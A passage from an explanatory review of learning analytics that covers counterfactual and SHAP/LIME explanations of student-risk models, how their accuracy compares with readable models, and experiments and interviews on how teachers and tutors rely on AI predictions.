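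Two papers from 2026 restrict the search to changes that make sense in education. *KTCF* (Kim, Lee and Kim, 2026) deals with knowledge tracing, in which a model predicts from a pupil's past answers whether they will get the next question right. Its method can only change wrong answers to right ones, and it favours topics close to the one the pupil is struggling with. Kim, Lee and Kim compared it with older methods on a large set of recorded answers. An unrestricted search based on the 2017 method changed 67 past answers on average, about 40 of them from right to wrong, which no teacher would suggest. The best version of KTCF made no such changes and reached the wanted prediction 93% of the time, but it still changed about 50 answers, a quarter of the pupil's record, so even the "smallest change" can mean a lot of work for the pupil.

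In *From Student Risk Prediction to SC2R*, Le, Abel and Laforge (2026) used Open University data to generate plans for students one or two weeks before an assessment. Possible actions included reviewing quizzes, revisiting pages and attending a support session. Each plan had to fit before the deadline, stay within a limit on effort and not change fixed characteristics such as age. The software produced 127,972 plans, which averaged about one action each and raised the predicted chance of passing by 38 percentage points. The researchers also checked whether the resources would be available in 200 cases and found that 12.5% of the plans were impossible.

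A gain of 38 points from about one action is hard to believe as a forecast of what would happen to a student. It more likely arises because students who click on quizzes also do many other things that help them pass. Le and colleagues do not claim that following the plans would improve results. The plans also scored only 0.23 for stability when the researchers retrained the model, compared with 0.66 when they added small random changes to the inputs. A student could therefore get different advice after an annual update despite behaving the same way.

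### When the explanations disagree

Marek's figures differed between SHAP and LIME, but both methods put lateness first. The methods disagree more on real courses. In *Evaluating the Explainers*, Swamy, Krco and colleagues (2022) trained a neural network for each of five open online courses at EPFL, a technical university in Lausanne, and ran five explanation methods on 100 students from each course. The importance scores grouped by method rather than by course, so changing the method altered the apparent reasons more than changing the course did. Two versions of SHAP agreed closely, as they should, while LIME's scores were far from those of every other method.

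The researchers also checked three of the methods against an instructor's map of which weeks in a signal-processing course depended on skills from earlier weeks. Based on this map, a good explanation of results in week 5 should point to work done in week 4. All three methods partly did this, but for week 9, LIME missed the link to the earlier weeks.

In *Trusting the Explainers*, Swamy, Du and colleagues (2022) then asked university teachers which explanations they believed. They used nine EPFL courses in five pairs, each pair differing in one respect, such as the language of instruction or whether the course was fully online. LIME and SHAP again picked out very different inputs for the same course, with no strong correlation between them. Sometimes they also differed on whether an input pointed to success or failure. In two online courses, SHAP treated the number of different quiz problems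 a student attempted as a sign of failure, while LIME treated it as neutral or as a sign of success, so a lecturer deciding whether to set more quizzes would get conflicting guidance.

For the interviews, 21 educators each saw two of the courses. First they chose the inputs that they expected to separate passing from failing students. Then they saw three unlabelled explanations and said which they agreed with most. One came from SHAP and one from LIME. The researchers had made the third wrong on purpose, by taking a counterfactual-type explanation and switching signs of passing to signs of failing. Converted from percentages into people, the choices were:

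| Course | SHAP | LIME | Deliberately wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming, flipped classroom | 8 | 1 | 1 |
| Programming, open online course | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Numerical analysis, open online course | 6 | 0 | 5 |
| Geomatics, open online course | 0 | 9 | 2 |

Each of the 21 educators chose an explanation for two of the four courses. They chose the wrong one 12 times out of 42, when picking at random would have produced about 14 wrong choices. Only three educators chose the same method for both of their courses.

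Swamy and colleagues think that the educators trusted whichever explanation matched their existing beliefs. This is plausible but weakly supported, since the inputs the educators had picked beforehand agreed with their chosen explanation only 26% of the time. Many may also have been unable to judge the explanations. All of them had technical backgrounds, and recruitment through the researchers' own networks skewed the sample, so lecturers in general would probably find the task harder. However, the charts showed averages for a whole course. A teacher might do better with an explanation of one student whose work they know, but the study did not test this.

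In the last part of the interviews, 18 of the 21 educators suggested at least one way to improve a course, such as spreading the problems more evenly or shortening the videos. The researchers count this in favour of the explanations, but it is weak evidence, because experienced teachers can suggest improvements from almost any chart and nobody tried the ideas out. Several participants also struggled with what they could conclude from the charts. A long bar for time spent on videos meant that the model used this input heavily, not that watching more videos led to passing.

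### Explanations in the teacher's own terms

Teachers may find it easier to judge an explanation based on the subject they teach than one based on clicks. *The Impact of Explainable AI on Teachers' Trust and Acceptance* (Feldman-Maggor et al., 2025) tested this with 41 practising school chemistry teachers, who each saw several types of explanation for an AI system's recommendations. They understood explanations based on the subject better than those based on data. In an invented example, a chemistry teacher could check the explanation "this pupil balances equations correctly but confuses moles with grams" against the pupil's work, but couldn't do the same with a statement that the pupil resembles a statistical cluster.

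The study also found that understanding, trust and acceptance of the recommendations rose together, and that teachers' views on pedagogy and the prospect of less work affected acceptance too. Greater acceptance is useful only if the recommendations are right, since a clear explanation can also lead teachers to accept a wrong one. The finding about subject terms probably applies to university lecturers, who know their subjects at least as well as the teachers in the study. It may be less useful for predictions of dropout, because many of the inputs, such as logins and enrolment dates, have no equivalent in the subject.

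Qiu, Thomas and colleagues (2026), in *From Heuristics to Analytics*, found a related problem with model-generated labels that sound educational. They interviewed eight American college students who tutor school mathematics online. The tutors set weekly goals for pupils using a dashboard that gave no recommendation, a recommended goal, or a recommended goal with reasons. They were sceptical of reasons that mentioned a pupil's "ability" or the "difficulty" of the work unless the dashboard defined the terms clearly. One objected to showing children the words "low learning rate". The scepticism was reasonable, because "ability" was a number estimated from past answers, which a tutor could easily mistake for a judgement about the child.

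Yet all eight part-time tutors were most influenced by the version that gave reasons, even though some of the scenarios deliberately went against their intuition. They particularly liked reasons based on several weeks of a pupil's history, and they wanted the final say over the goal. The study did not measure whether the goals were better as a result. Because it involved only eight tutors, it is best treated as a warning that people can doubt the terms in an explanation and still be influenced by it.

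Some of these methods have been tested with teachers much more than others. *Trusting the Explainers* tested LIME and SHAP with university educators, but only as summaries of whole courses. Kim and colleagues also cite a 2024 study by Lu and colleagues in which SHAP-based explanations of knowledge tracing increased the trust and knowledge of students and teachers. Counterfactuals have been tested much less with teachers. KTCF and SC2R were tested on recorded data, and the only counterfactual-type explanation that educators in Swamy's study saw was the one the researchers had falsified. The rules in *EduRiskX* were also tested on Open University records, not with teachers.

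### Readable models and accuracy

These problems give universities a reason to use only models that staff can read directly. Lundberg and Lee, who developed SHAP to explain more complex models, accept that "the best explanation of a simple model is the model itself". With a logistic regression, staff don't have to choose between LIME and SHAP or wonder whether the explanation is faithful to the model. A tutor who spots missing data, as with Hana's paper worksheets, can also see exactly how much the mistake added to the score. In 2017, Wachter and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet worked out how to convey the limits of local approximations such as LIME to lay people. The choices made by the educators in Swamy's study suggest that this was still a problem five years later.

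The usual reply is that complicated models are more accurate, so a university that insists on readable ones will miss students whom it could have helped. This is often true of large datasets in general. On student data the difference seems to be small. Le and colleagues compared several models two weeks before an assessment, using the AUC, which is the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen student who passes above a randomly chosen student who fails:

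| Model | AUC |
|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.884 |
| Recurrent neural network (BiLSTM) | 0.888 |
| Basic neural network (MLP) | 0.895 |
| Boosted decision trees (XGBoost) | 0.898 |
| Transformer-style neural network | 0.898 |

Out of 1,000 such pairs of students, the best models would put 898 in the right order and logistic regression 884. Qiu and colleagues predicted how many new skills 425 American school pupils would master each week. Linear models were off by 3.60 skills on average, tree-based models by 3.50 and neural networks by 3.68, and the differences were negligible. Neural networks were worse than the simpler models at predicting practice time when they had only a short history to learn from, as is usual early in a course.

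Still, these comparisons slightly overstate the case for readable models, because the logistic regression that did so well is not easy to read. It used counts of clicks for each type of activity over the past 7, 14 and 28 days, along with assessment history and student characteristics. The 7-day clicks are also part of the 14-day and 28-day counts, so the model can give one count a positive weight and another a negative weight without either meaning much alone. Ribeiro and colleagues similarly argue that nobody can follow a linear model with hundreds of inputs, even when every weight is shown. A tutor could follow a model with six inputs, or the three-line rule list that gave Marek 50%, but neither comparison shows how much accuracy a model that short would lose.

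For predictions like these, it seems reasonable to start with a logistic regression on a few inputs and to expect anyone selling a more complicated model to show what it adds. If advisers can see 80 students, the useful figure is how many more of the students who go on to fail would be among those 80. A higher AUC is not enough, because it summarises performance across every possible threshold and the university will use only one.

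## Relying on a prediction too much or too little

A good list of 80 students helps only if the tutor acts on the right names. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 experiments on how people use advice from AI. Following Schemmer and colleagues (2023), it defines appropriate reliance as the ability to tell correct advice from incorrect advice and act accordingly. A tutor can fall short by following a wrong recommendation (over-reliance) or rejecting a correct one (under-reliance).

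### Counting both kinds of mistake

Suppose a tutor on the 400-student course is deciding which of the 80 flagged students to offer an appointment. Forty of the flags are right and 40 are false alarms.

| | Flag is right | Flag is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Tutor follows it | 36 (appropriate) | 30 (over-reliance) |
| Tutor rejects it | 4 (under-reliance) | 10 (appropriate) |

The simplest formulas divide each kind of mistake by the number of chances to make it:

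over-reliance = wrong recommendations followed / all wrong recommendations = 30 / 40 = 75%

under-reliance = right recommendations rejected / all right recommendations = 4 / 40 = 10%

The under-reliance and over-reliance rates mean little on their own. A tutor who followed all 80 flags would have an under-reliance of 0% but an over-reliance of 100%. The share of flags followed, here 66 out of 80, is even less informative, because a tutor who chose 66 flags at random would have the same share, and on average only 33 of those flags would be correct.

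The table leaves out the 20 missed students, but a tutor who looks only at the list also follows a wrong output for them.

Nor does the table show how often a flag changed her mind. Suppose that she had first gone through the class list and made her own guesses. Of the 40 false alarms, she already expected 18 students to fail, so the flag made no difference. She expected the other 22 to pass, and the flag talked her out of 12 of those correct guesses. Of the 40 correct flags, she had expected 25 students to fail and 15 to pass, and the flag corrected 11 of the 15 mistakes. Schemmer and colleagues' measures count only the cases where the person and the software first disagreed and one of them was right:

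relative AI reliance = wrong guesses corrected / wrong guesses that met right advice = 11 / 15 = 73%

relative self-reliance = right guesses kept / right guesses that met wrong advice = 10 / 22 = 45%

Raees and Papangelis give another formula for over-reliance, which divides the 12 abandoned correct guesses by all 37 disagreements and gives 32%. The same tutor's over-reliance is therefore 75% or 32% depending on the formula, so percentages from two studies are comparable only if the researchers used the same one.

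### Trust and behaviour

Trust is an attitude, while reliance is behaviour. A tutor who thinks the risk scores are nonsense may still write to every flagged student because the university requires her to do so within 48 hours. Another tutor may praise the dashboard in a survey but never open it.

*Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) describes an experiment that tested how teachers respond to a wrong suggested grade. The researchers showed 1,339 Greek school teachers a pupil's exercise with a suggested grade of 5 out of 10, which they randomly attributed to a colleague or to an algorithm. The teachers also saw a list of which of the five answers were correct, so they could work out the fair grade. For some teachers the work deserved 8, which made the suggestion too harsh, and for others it deserved 2, which made it too lenient. Each teacher then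 gave the exercise a grade.

The teachers rated the algorithm lower than the colleague, yet they corrected its harsh grades less. When the suggested grade was harsh, their own grades were on average 1.59 points from the fair one if the suggestion came from the algorithm and 1.39 if it came from the colleague, a difference of 14% (22% in the researchers' regression estimate). The researchers detected no difference when the suggestions were lenient. Asking these teachers only about trust would not have revealed that they deferred more to the algorithm when its grades were harsh. The nearest equivalent of a harsh grade in learning analytics is a false alarm, but the experiment did not include predictions about students.

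### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on automated output and discount information that contradicts it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes two forms, both known from aviation and monitoring work: overlooking a problem that the system failed to flag, and acting on its incorrect advice. In teaching, the first might be a lecturer who sees a student struggling in seminars but does nothing because the system has not flagged the student. The second might be an adviser who responds to a false alarm by steering a student into a lighter course load without checking the student's coursework.

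*‘This Student Needs to Stay Back’* (Mai, Köchling and Wehner, 2021) is the best-known experiment on how far teaching staff would follow learning analytics, although it measured something slightly different. In each of 16 rounds, 372 instructors in Germany saw two fictitious pupils and chose the better performer. The profiles gave each pupil's name and picture, activity on a learning platform, number of online exams taken out of 18, parental support, and the platform's recommendation, either "Promotion is recommended" or "Promotion is endangered".

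The researchers used the choices to calculate how much each piece of information mattered. Exams taken accounted for 33% of the total, the recommendation for 26%, platform activity for 21%, parental support for 12%, and the name and picture for 8%. These percentages measure relative influence, so the 26% does not mean that instructors followed the recommendation in about a quarter of their decisions. The weights also depend on the range of values in the profiles. If the pupils had taken 8 or 10 exams rather than 3, 9 or 17, exams taken would probably have counted for less and the recommendation for more.

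Mai and colleagues conclude that instructors "heavily relied" on the recommendation, but neither pupil was the right answer, so the experiment shows that the recommendation influenced instructors, not that they relied on it too much. Using it might even have been sensible, because although the paper describes the recommendation as unexplained, the instructions in its appendix list four indicators behind the platform's at-risk label, including meeting deadlines and taking part in forums. The participants also may not have been university teachers. The paper uses "instructor" for both school and university staff without separating them, but the task was to grade a school class of 32, and participants averaged 16 years in the school system. Mai and colleagues suggest that the setting resembles a university more than a small school class, because lecturers often know their students less well.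 That is reasonable, but the result is still only a hypothesis about lecturers.

### Algorithm aversion

Algorithm aversion is the opposite tendency, in which people abandon a model after seeing it make a mistake. The term comes from a 2015 paper by Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, "Algorithm Aversion: People Erroneously Avoid Algorithms After Seeing Them Err". Dropping a model that does worse than the alternative is sensible, so it doesn't count as algorithm aversion.

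On the course of 400, half the model's flags are wrong, so there is about an 88% chance that at least one of the first three students a tutor contacts was flagged wrongly. If she then ignores the list because of mistakes that were predictable from the model's error rate, she loses the benefit of the 40 correct flags.

Later work suggests that aversion is less general than it first appeared. A 2019 paper by Logg, Minson and Moore reported "algorithm appreciation", a preference for algorithmic over human judgement. *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice*, an experiment with trainee teachers, treats responses as varying between users and situations. The Greek teachers, for instance, deferred more to the algorithm only when its grade was harsh. A university therefore can't assume in advance whether its lecturers will rely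 on predictions too much or too little. A lecturer who rejects a flag isn't necessarily averse to algorithms, because they may know something about the student that isn't in the model's data.

### Confirmation

Confirmation bias leads people to look for, interpret and remember information in ways that support what they already believe. It can lead teachers to accept only the predictions that fit their beliefs. For example, a lecturer who thinks a quiet student is lazy takes the red mark as proof, but dismisses the same mark beside a student who talks a lot in class.

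This lecturer would make the same decisions without the system, so her relative AI reliance would be 0%, even though she might agree with most of the flags and seem to be using it well. The software would have changed only her confidence, and she might now tell a colleague that "the data" show the quiet student isn't trying.

Swamy and colleagues suspected something similar of the educators who chose between SHAP, LIME and a falsified explanation, though their evidence was weak. A proper test would record each lecturer's opinion of a student before showing the prediction. Without that record, a lecturer who follows a wrong flag could be showing either confirmation bias or automation bias.

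### When a label changes how a teacher sees a student

A flag is meant to get a student help, but it could also lower the teacher's expectations of them. The teacher might then mark the student's work more harshly, set easier tasks or stop asking them questions, and the student might do worse as a result. The flag would then look correct even if it had been a false alarm. Successful help has the opposite effect, because a correct flag looks like a false alarm once the student improves.

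The closest evidence from university staff concerns software that estimates whether AI wrote a text. Du, Liu and Xian (2026), in *Automation bias in teachers’ evaluation of student writing*, asked 214 university teachers to mark the same Chinese course paper. Each teacher also received a made-up report that put the paper's AI content at either 7% or 87%, and some reports highlighted sentences in red. Teachers who saw 87% gave the paper lower overall marks and lower ratings for originality, language and logical structure.

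A low rating for originality is understandable if a teacher believes that AI wrote the paper. The low rating for logical structure is stronger evidence of over-reliance, because the argument was the same whoever wrote it. But only 16 of the 214 participants had ever used such a tool, everyone marked the same paper, and the contrast between 7% and 87% was deliberately extreme. An at-risk flag also doesn't imply misconduct, so it might have a weaker effect or prompt sympathy instead.

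Experiments therefore provide good evidence that a label can change how teachers judge identical work. The evidence that risk flags lower lecturers' expectations is only indirect, and these experiments did not follow real students to see whether a label made them do worse. The risk is plausible enough to justify a university hiding flags from whoever is marking, which takes little effort.

### Persuasive reasons and familiar inputs

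Explaining an AI's recommendations can make people more likely to accept them, whether or not they are correct. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) reports this effect in a study using three datasets, in which participants received advice from an AI about as accurate as the participants themselves. The advice improved their performance, but adding explanations did not improve it further.

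A later experiment found much the same in an educational task. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *AI Knows Best?*, asked 47 trained tutors and 48 people recruited online to judge whether a tutor's praise for a student was effective. They saw either no AI verdict, a verdict alone, or a verdict with written reasons, highlighted text or both. The researchers arranged for the AI to be right 80% of the time. The table gives the share of wrong judgements, with the no-AI rows covering the same kinds of item:

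| | Tutors | Others |
|---|---|---|
| **Items the AI got wrong** | | |
| No AI verdict | 52% | 54% |
| Verdict alone | 66% | 76% |
| Verdict with written reasons | 75% | 80% |
| **Items the AI got right** | | |
| No AI verdict | 25% | 22% |
| Verdict alone | 21% | 13% |
| Verdict with written reasons | 16% | 12% |

Tutors working without the AI misjudged about half of the items it got wrong. Seeing its verdict raised that share by 14 percentage points, to about two-thirds. Without the no-AI rows, all of these errors would look like over-reliance. Written reasons made both groups follow the AI more, so their accuracy rose on items it got right and fell on items it got wrong. The reasons barely changed overall accuracy and nearly doubled the time tutors spent on each item.

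Later studies have not consistently found that explanations do harm. Raees and Papangelis list experiments in which showing similar examples or important inputs had no clear effect on appropriate reliance, and one in which explanations presented as logical arguments improved it. The type of explanation and how easy it is to check probably matter more than whether one is given.

A model's inputs can also make people more likely to accept its predictions. *Human-crafted Features in Machine Learning Increase Trust but Risk Over-reliance* (Tang and Bosch, 2025) compared models that used inputs designed by experts with models that used inputs generated by software. An expert input might be the number of tests on which a student beat the class average, while a software-generated one might be the correlation of a line fitted to the student's recent mouse clicks. Participants guessed whether real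 students had passed, saw a model's prediction, and could then change their guesses. All the models were right between 70% and 75% of the time.

The participants were 179 American college students recruited online, not teachers. On average, they made these numbers of decisions of each kind:

| | Expert inputs | Featuretools (software) | TSFRESH (software) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appropriate | 8.71 | 7.89 | 6.77 |
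| Over-reliance | 2.41 | 2.34 | 1.81 |
| Under-reliance | 0.88 | 1.76 | 3.42 |

The columns add up to about 12 decisions, although the paper describes 36 rounds, so we can use the figures to compare the models but not to calculate rates. Students trusted the expert inputs more from the start and followed more wrong predictions based on them. But compared with TSFRESH, the expert inputs added only 0.6 cases of over-reliance and removed about 2.5 of under-reliance. If both mistakes are equally harmful, the expert inputs were clearly better. The warning in the title matters more where following a wrong prediction does real damage, such as advising a student to withdraw. Lecturers might react similarly, but they also know how courses work, and we can't tell from the experiment whether that knowledge would make them more careful or more confident.

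### Does low literacy cause poor reliance?

Mai and colleagues recommend training instructors in how algorithms work because, they argue, limited understanding leads to biased decisions. That is plausible, since a tutor who doesn't know that half the flags are false alarms has little reason to check them, but they did not test this in their experiment. A direct test would give the same teachers an objectively scored literacy test and a set of predictions to act on, some of them wrong. Nobody appears to have published such a study of university teachers using predictions about students.

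In the Greek experiment, which provides the closest evidence, the teachers who deferred most to the algorithm were younger, highly educated and confident with technology. This is the opposite of what we would expect if technological skill protected people from over-reliance. However, the teachers rated their own technological literacy, and *How to Assess AI Literacy* (Zhang, 2026) found groups of school teachers whose self-ratings were well above or below their test results. The Greek finding may therefore reflect confidence rather than knowledge. *Knowing About Knowing* (He, Kuiper and Gadiraju, 2023) similarly concludes, from an experiment with online workers, that overestimating one's own competence can hinder appropriate reliance.

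*Students' Reliance on AI in Higher Education* (Pitts, 2025) measured both over-reliance and under-reliance in the same students. It measured their AI literacy first, then had them solve programming problems with an assistant that gave both accurate and misleading advice. A study of lecturers could use the same design. Teaching people about AI has had mixed results so far. *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026) reports that lessons improved how students managed their use of a chatbot in a science task, but it cites a 2025 preprint that, according to its title, found that a short course did not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations. *Misalignment Between Educators' Testing and End Users' Behavior* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) notes that evidence on AI training for educators comes largely from self-reports, knowledge tests and interviews, which reveal little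 about what people do afterwards.

Even a perfectly literate tutor could make the same mistakes for other reasons, such as workload. If checking a student's coursework takes ten minutes, checking all 80 takes more than 13 hours, so the tutor may follow the flags despite knowing that half are wrong. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with AI suggestions. They were less likely to correct wrong suggestions when doing so took extra effort, or when they had more favourable attitudes to AI. This supports effort as a cause, although labelling data is very different from advising students.

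Experience also affects how people use predictions, but even experienced people follow wrong ones. In Chen and colleagues' study, the trained tutors followed fewer wrong verdicts than the other participants but rejected more right ones. The tutors were 22 years old on average, so the result is weak evidence about veteran lecturers. There is evidence from medicine on more experienced professionals. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from about 80% to 20% among inexperienced readers and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones.

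The number of mistakes also depends on how often the model is wrong. A tutor with an over-reliance of 75% makes 30 mistakes when 40 flags are wrong, but about 8 when only 10 are wrong. Chen and colleagues' participants would have done better on average by accepting every verdict, since the AI was right 80% of the time and neither group reached that accuracy. With a poor model, the same habit would lead to many bad decisions. A university that finds its staff making bad decisions from predictions should therefore check the model's error rate and the time allowed for each student before concluding that staff need training in algorithms.

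## What teachers do with predictions in real courses

Lecturers in real courses already know something about their students and can usually ignore a dashboard. In the most detailed study of such lecturers, Olney and colleagues interviewed 30 Open University tutors about a dashboard available to them in 2017–18.

### The Open University's dashboard

At the Open University, academics write the course materials, and part-time tutors working from home support students by phone, email and online tutorials. Ten science and technology courses volunteered for the study. They had about 7,500 students and 375 tutors, or roughly 20 students per tutor.

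Alongside the click graph and the student's assignment marks, the dashboard used a colour to predict whether the student would submit the next assignment: green for yes, amber for probably not and red for no. Four models, trained on the previous year's students in the same course, produced the predictions:

- **A naive Bayes classifier** starts from the share of past students who did not submit and adjusts it for each fact about the current student. Suppose that 20% did not submit, and that 60% of them had ignored the forum, compared with 30% of the students who did submit. For a student who ignores the forum, the model compares 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12 with 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24. The chance of non-submission is then 0.12 / 0.36, or 33%.
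- **A classification tree** sorts students by a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether they have opened this week's materials, and predicts what most past students with the same answers did.
- **A nearest-neighbour model using demographic data** finds the past students most similar in characteristics such as age, gender, region and previous education, and predicts what most of them did.
- **A nearest-neighbour model using activity data** does the same with students' use of the course website.

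The system then predicts non-submission only if at least three of the four models do, so a two-two split counts as a prediction that the student will submit. A student's age or region can make a prediction of non-submission more likely before they have opened a page. Tutors could not work any of this out from a colour, and many were unwilling to act on the predictions alone because they did not know where the predictions came from.

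### What the tutors did with it

Olney and colleagues first invited tutors at random, but too few accepted, so they opened the interviews to everyone in the pilot. The 30 volunteers came from six of the ten courses. Of these, 25 criticised the predictions, with comments such as "useless" and "a bit too crude", and many complained about how often the predictions were wrong. The other five were more positive. One praised the predictions for matching what the tutor already knew about the students, which suggests that the predictions were accurate but added little.

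The paper treats "will submit" as the positive result, so its "false positive" is a student who the system predicted would submit but who did not. This is the same error as a missed student in the course of 400. Its "false negative" is a false alarm. Tutors complained about both kinds of error.

The interviews revealed five reasons for using the dashboard, and some tutors had more than one:

| Reason | Tutors |
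|---|---|
| To confirm a belief about a student or seek reassurance | 21 |
| A particular moment, such as an approaching deadline or a reminder | 9 |
| A prediction that had led, or would lead, them to act | 7 |
| Curiosity | 5 |
| No particular reason | 4 |

The 21 tutors who wanted confirmation were typically already worried about a student, perhaps because of a missed assignment or a troubling email, and then looked at the student's clicks rather than the prediction. Several did this to feel more confident before phoning the student or making a referral. This seems a sensible use of the data, although it can only help students the tutor already has in mind. Clicks can also be falsely reassuring, since a student may visit the website every day and understand very little.

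The seven tutors who had acted on a prediction, or were willing to, said they would do so only if they had no other information suggesting it was wrong. One had referred a student to the support team and another had emailed the whole group. The other five had tried to contact the student or said they would. Only one of the 30 tutors could name a case in which a prediction had revealed a problem they had not known about, and this tutor believed the student had stayed on the course as a result. In another set of interviews, with six Open University tutors, one said the system usually confirmed her suspicions but had alerted her to two students she had not been worried about.

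Nineteen tutors said the dashboard had given them limited help in supporting students, and 11 said it had given none. Six of the 19 used its data to structure difficult conversations, including disputes with students. Using the data this way is risky on courses taught mainly from printed books.

Use of the dashboard also fell during the year. Olney and colleagues counted each tutor at most once a week and found 765 visits in weeks 1 to 11, 384 in weeks 12 to 23, and 205 from week 24 onwards. They describe this as roughly halving every 11 weeks, but two of the courses lasted only 24 weeks, so have no figures for the last period. For the other eight, the counts were 636, 310 and 205. If those courses ended in week 32, they averaged about 58 visits a week in the first period, 26 in the second and 23 in the third, so most of the fall came early and use then levelled off.

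### Why they used it so little

Staff may have made little use of the dashboard because they lacked the time, skills or willingness. *Predictive Learning Analytics 'At Scale'* (Herodotou, Rienties and colleagues, 2019) examined the views of 20 managers involved in introducing the dashboard. According to Olney and colleagues, Herodotou's team attributed low use to contracts that did not require tutors to use analytics, resistance from academics, too little training time, and a lack of strong evidence that the predictions helped students. A later study by the same team added tutors' digital literacy and their beliefs about online teaching.

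Olney and colleagues object that the theories of technology acceptance and resistance to change behind these studies tend to blame users for low use. They suggest instead that the predictions were not good enough and addressed a problem that tutors did not have. Tutors most wanted to know about their students before the first assignment, but they considered the predictions unreliable at that point. After the assignment, they knew their students well enough to find the predictions largely unnecessary.

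Tutors already tracked students in their own ways. Earlier research by members of Olney's team found that they made lists of students to watch, often in a spreadsheet or on paper, by combining last login dates, missed assignments, disability flags and records of contact. A tutor could tell at once why a student was on the list and what to do about it. In the new study, 26 of the 30 tutors still used other sources alongside the dashboard.

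The models also suited some courses badly. Two courses were running for the first time, so the models had no data from previous students to learn from. Others relied on printed materials or allowed one assignment mark to substitute for another, so students could succeed in several ways that the models might not detect.

The second explanation fits these tutors better, mainly because each had so few students. Someone who teaches 20 people and marks their work will often notice a problem without a model. The volunteers were also probably more interested in the dashboard than other tutors, as Olney and colleagues point out, although people with a complaint may volunteer too. But the study does not report the models' error rates on these courses. A tutor who called the predictions inaccurate might have seen many mistakes, or might have given up after two or three, as people do in algorithm aversion.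 To find out which, the university could ask tutors to write down which students they expect not to submit, then compare their lists with the model's and with who actually submitted.

Across the whole university, 52 of the 58 tutors with access used the predictions in 2015–16 (90%), compared with 1,159 of 3,491 in 2018–19 (33%). The first users may have been unusually keen, or the system may have worked less well once it reached more courses. The share rose temporarily to 57% in 2017–18, when tutors in the science and technology pilot had to attend an hour's training to get access. That requirement would have kept most tutors unwilling to spend an hour on the system out of the count.

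### Tutors who used it more had better results

Two quantitative studies by Herodotou and colleagues, which Olney and colleagues acknowledge, found that greater use of the dashboard was associated with better student results. Both this finding and what the tutors said could be true, although they seem to contradict each other.

One Open University analysis covered 59 tutors and 1,325 students on nine first-year courses. It used each student's background, the course, and the tutor's experience, workload and use of the dashboard to predict who would complete and who would pass. Only the tutor's use of the dashboard and the student's best previous score were significant predictors. A student's odds of completing were 7.4 times as high for each unit of dashboard use. One unit appears to be the difference between a tutor who never logged in and one who logged in every week. If so, the odds would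 be only about 1.2 times as high for a tutor who logged in during an extra tenth of the weeks.

The analysis does not show that the dashboard caused the better results. A conscientious tutor probably logs in more often and also phones more students, answers emails faster and writes fuller comments on assignments. Her students would do better even if the dashboard showed nothing useful. Half of the tutors logged in during 13% of the weeks or fewer, so a few enthusiasts may also account for much of the association. Logins also don't show what a tutor looked at. If Olney's interviewees were typical, many of these visits were mainly to see the click graph rather than the prediction.

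A related analysis found that students whose tutors made average use of the predictions did better than the same tutors' students had done the year before, when the tutors had no access. Comparing each tutor's students across the two years removes some of the effect of lasting differences between tutors, but something else may also have changed, such as the course or how much attention tutors chose to give students. The university could test whether access itself helps by giving it to a randomly chosen half of the tutors who want it.

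### Instructors at Penn State

A more recent US study, *Data-Informed instruction* (Wu, Zipf and colleagues, 2025), examined Course Analytics, a tool built at Pennsylvania State University that combines enrolment records, grades and online activity. The study describes no risk predictions, so it shows what instructors do with student data in general. Of 126 active users, 26 answered a survey and 10 gave interviews. Over half of the survey respondents used the tool monthly, and the rest were split evenly between using it weekly and once a semester.

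The instructors found fixed information, such as students' majors, year of study and other current courses, easier to use than records of online activity. One who taught a course on natural disasters talked more about their economic effects when many of the students were taking business degrees. Another saw that many students were taking the same economics course, and arranged with its instructor that their midterm exams would not clash. This instructor also noticed how many students were retaking the class, and encouraged study groups more than usual. In each case, the instructor understood what the information meant and could act on it.

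Online activity seldom led to such obvious decisions. One instructor pointed out that the course had both an electronic and a printed textbook, so a student with little online activity might be reading on paper. Another found that one student had a D because his participation scores had not transferred from a separate learning tool. Instructors also complained of delays in updating the data, and some already got what they needed from the gradebook.

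In a companion study of a psychology course, Wu and colleagues show how misleading activity data can be. Students could choose between reading quizzes, discussion posts and a research paper. Those who chose the paper had to visit the instructor's office but probably had far less to do online. The data did not record which option a student had chosen, so a student researching a paper could look less engaged than one retaking a quiz.

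Ten of the 26 survey respondents described themselves as novices with student-level data or unfamiliar with it, although all were at least proficient with the learning management system. This gives some support to Herodotou's explanation. Some instructors saw no need for another tool, which also gives some support to Olney's. Class size may explain much of the disagreement. One instructor with fewer than 50 students knew everyone by the third week, but said this was harder with 100 or 200. Staff are therefore most likely to learn something new from predictions in large lecture courses. The study is too small to test this, and because it recruited active users, it provides little evidence about instructors who never opened the tool.

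### From a correct flag to a pass

Even when staff act on a prediction, the student may not respond, or may get help and still fail. In the course of 400 students, the model correctly flags 40 of the 60 who will fail, and the tutor in the earlier example follows 36 of those flags. Suppose half of these 36 students reply to her, and her help enables a third of those who reply to pass. Then six students pass who would otherwise have failed, and the failure rate falls from 15% to 13.5%.

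The flags account for only part of the improvement. Before seeing them, the tutor already expected 25 of the 36 students to fail. If she had contacted those 25 anyway, with the same success rate, about four would have passed. The model therefore accounts for the other two passes, which lowered the failure rate by half a percentage point.

Chance could easily hide effects of this size. Researchers would need about 8,500 students in each of two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 15% to 13.5%, and tens of thousands to detect the model's own contribution. A study that finds no effect may therefore have missed a small one, but an accurate model alone is not a reason for a university to expect a dramatic change.

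Some evaluations compare students who received help with students who did not, which can show that the help works but not that the model identified the right students. To test the predictions, researchers need to compare staff who have the predictions with staff who don't.

### Evaluations of support triggered by predictions

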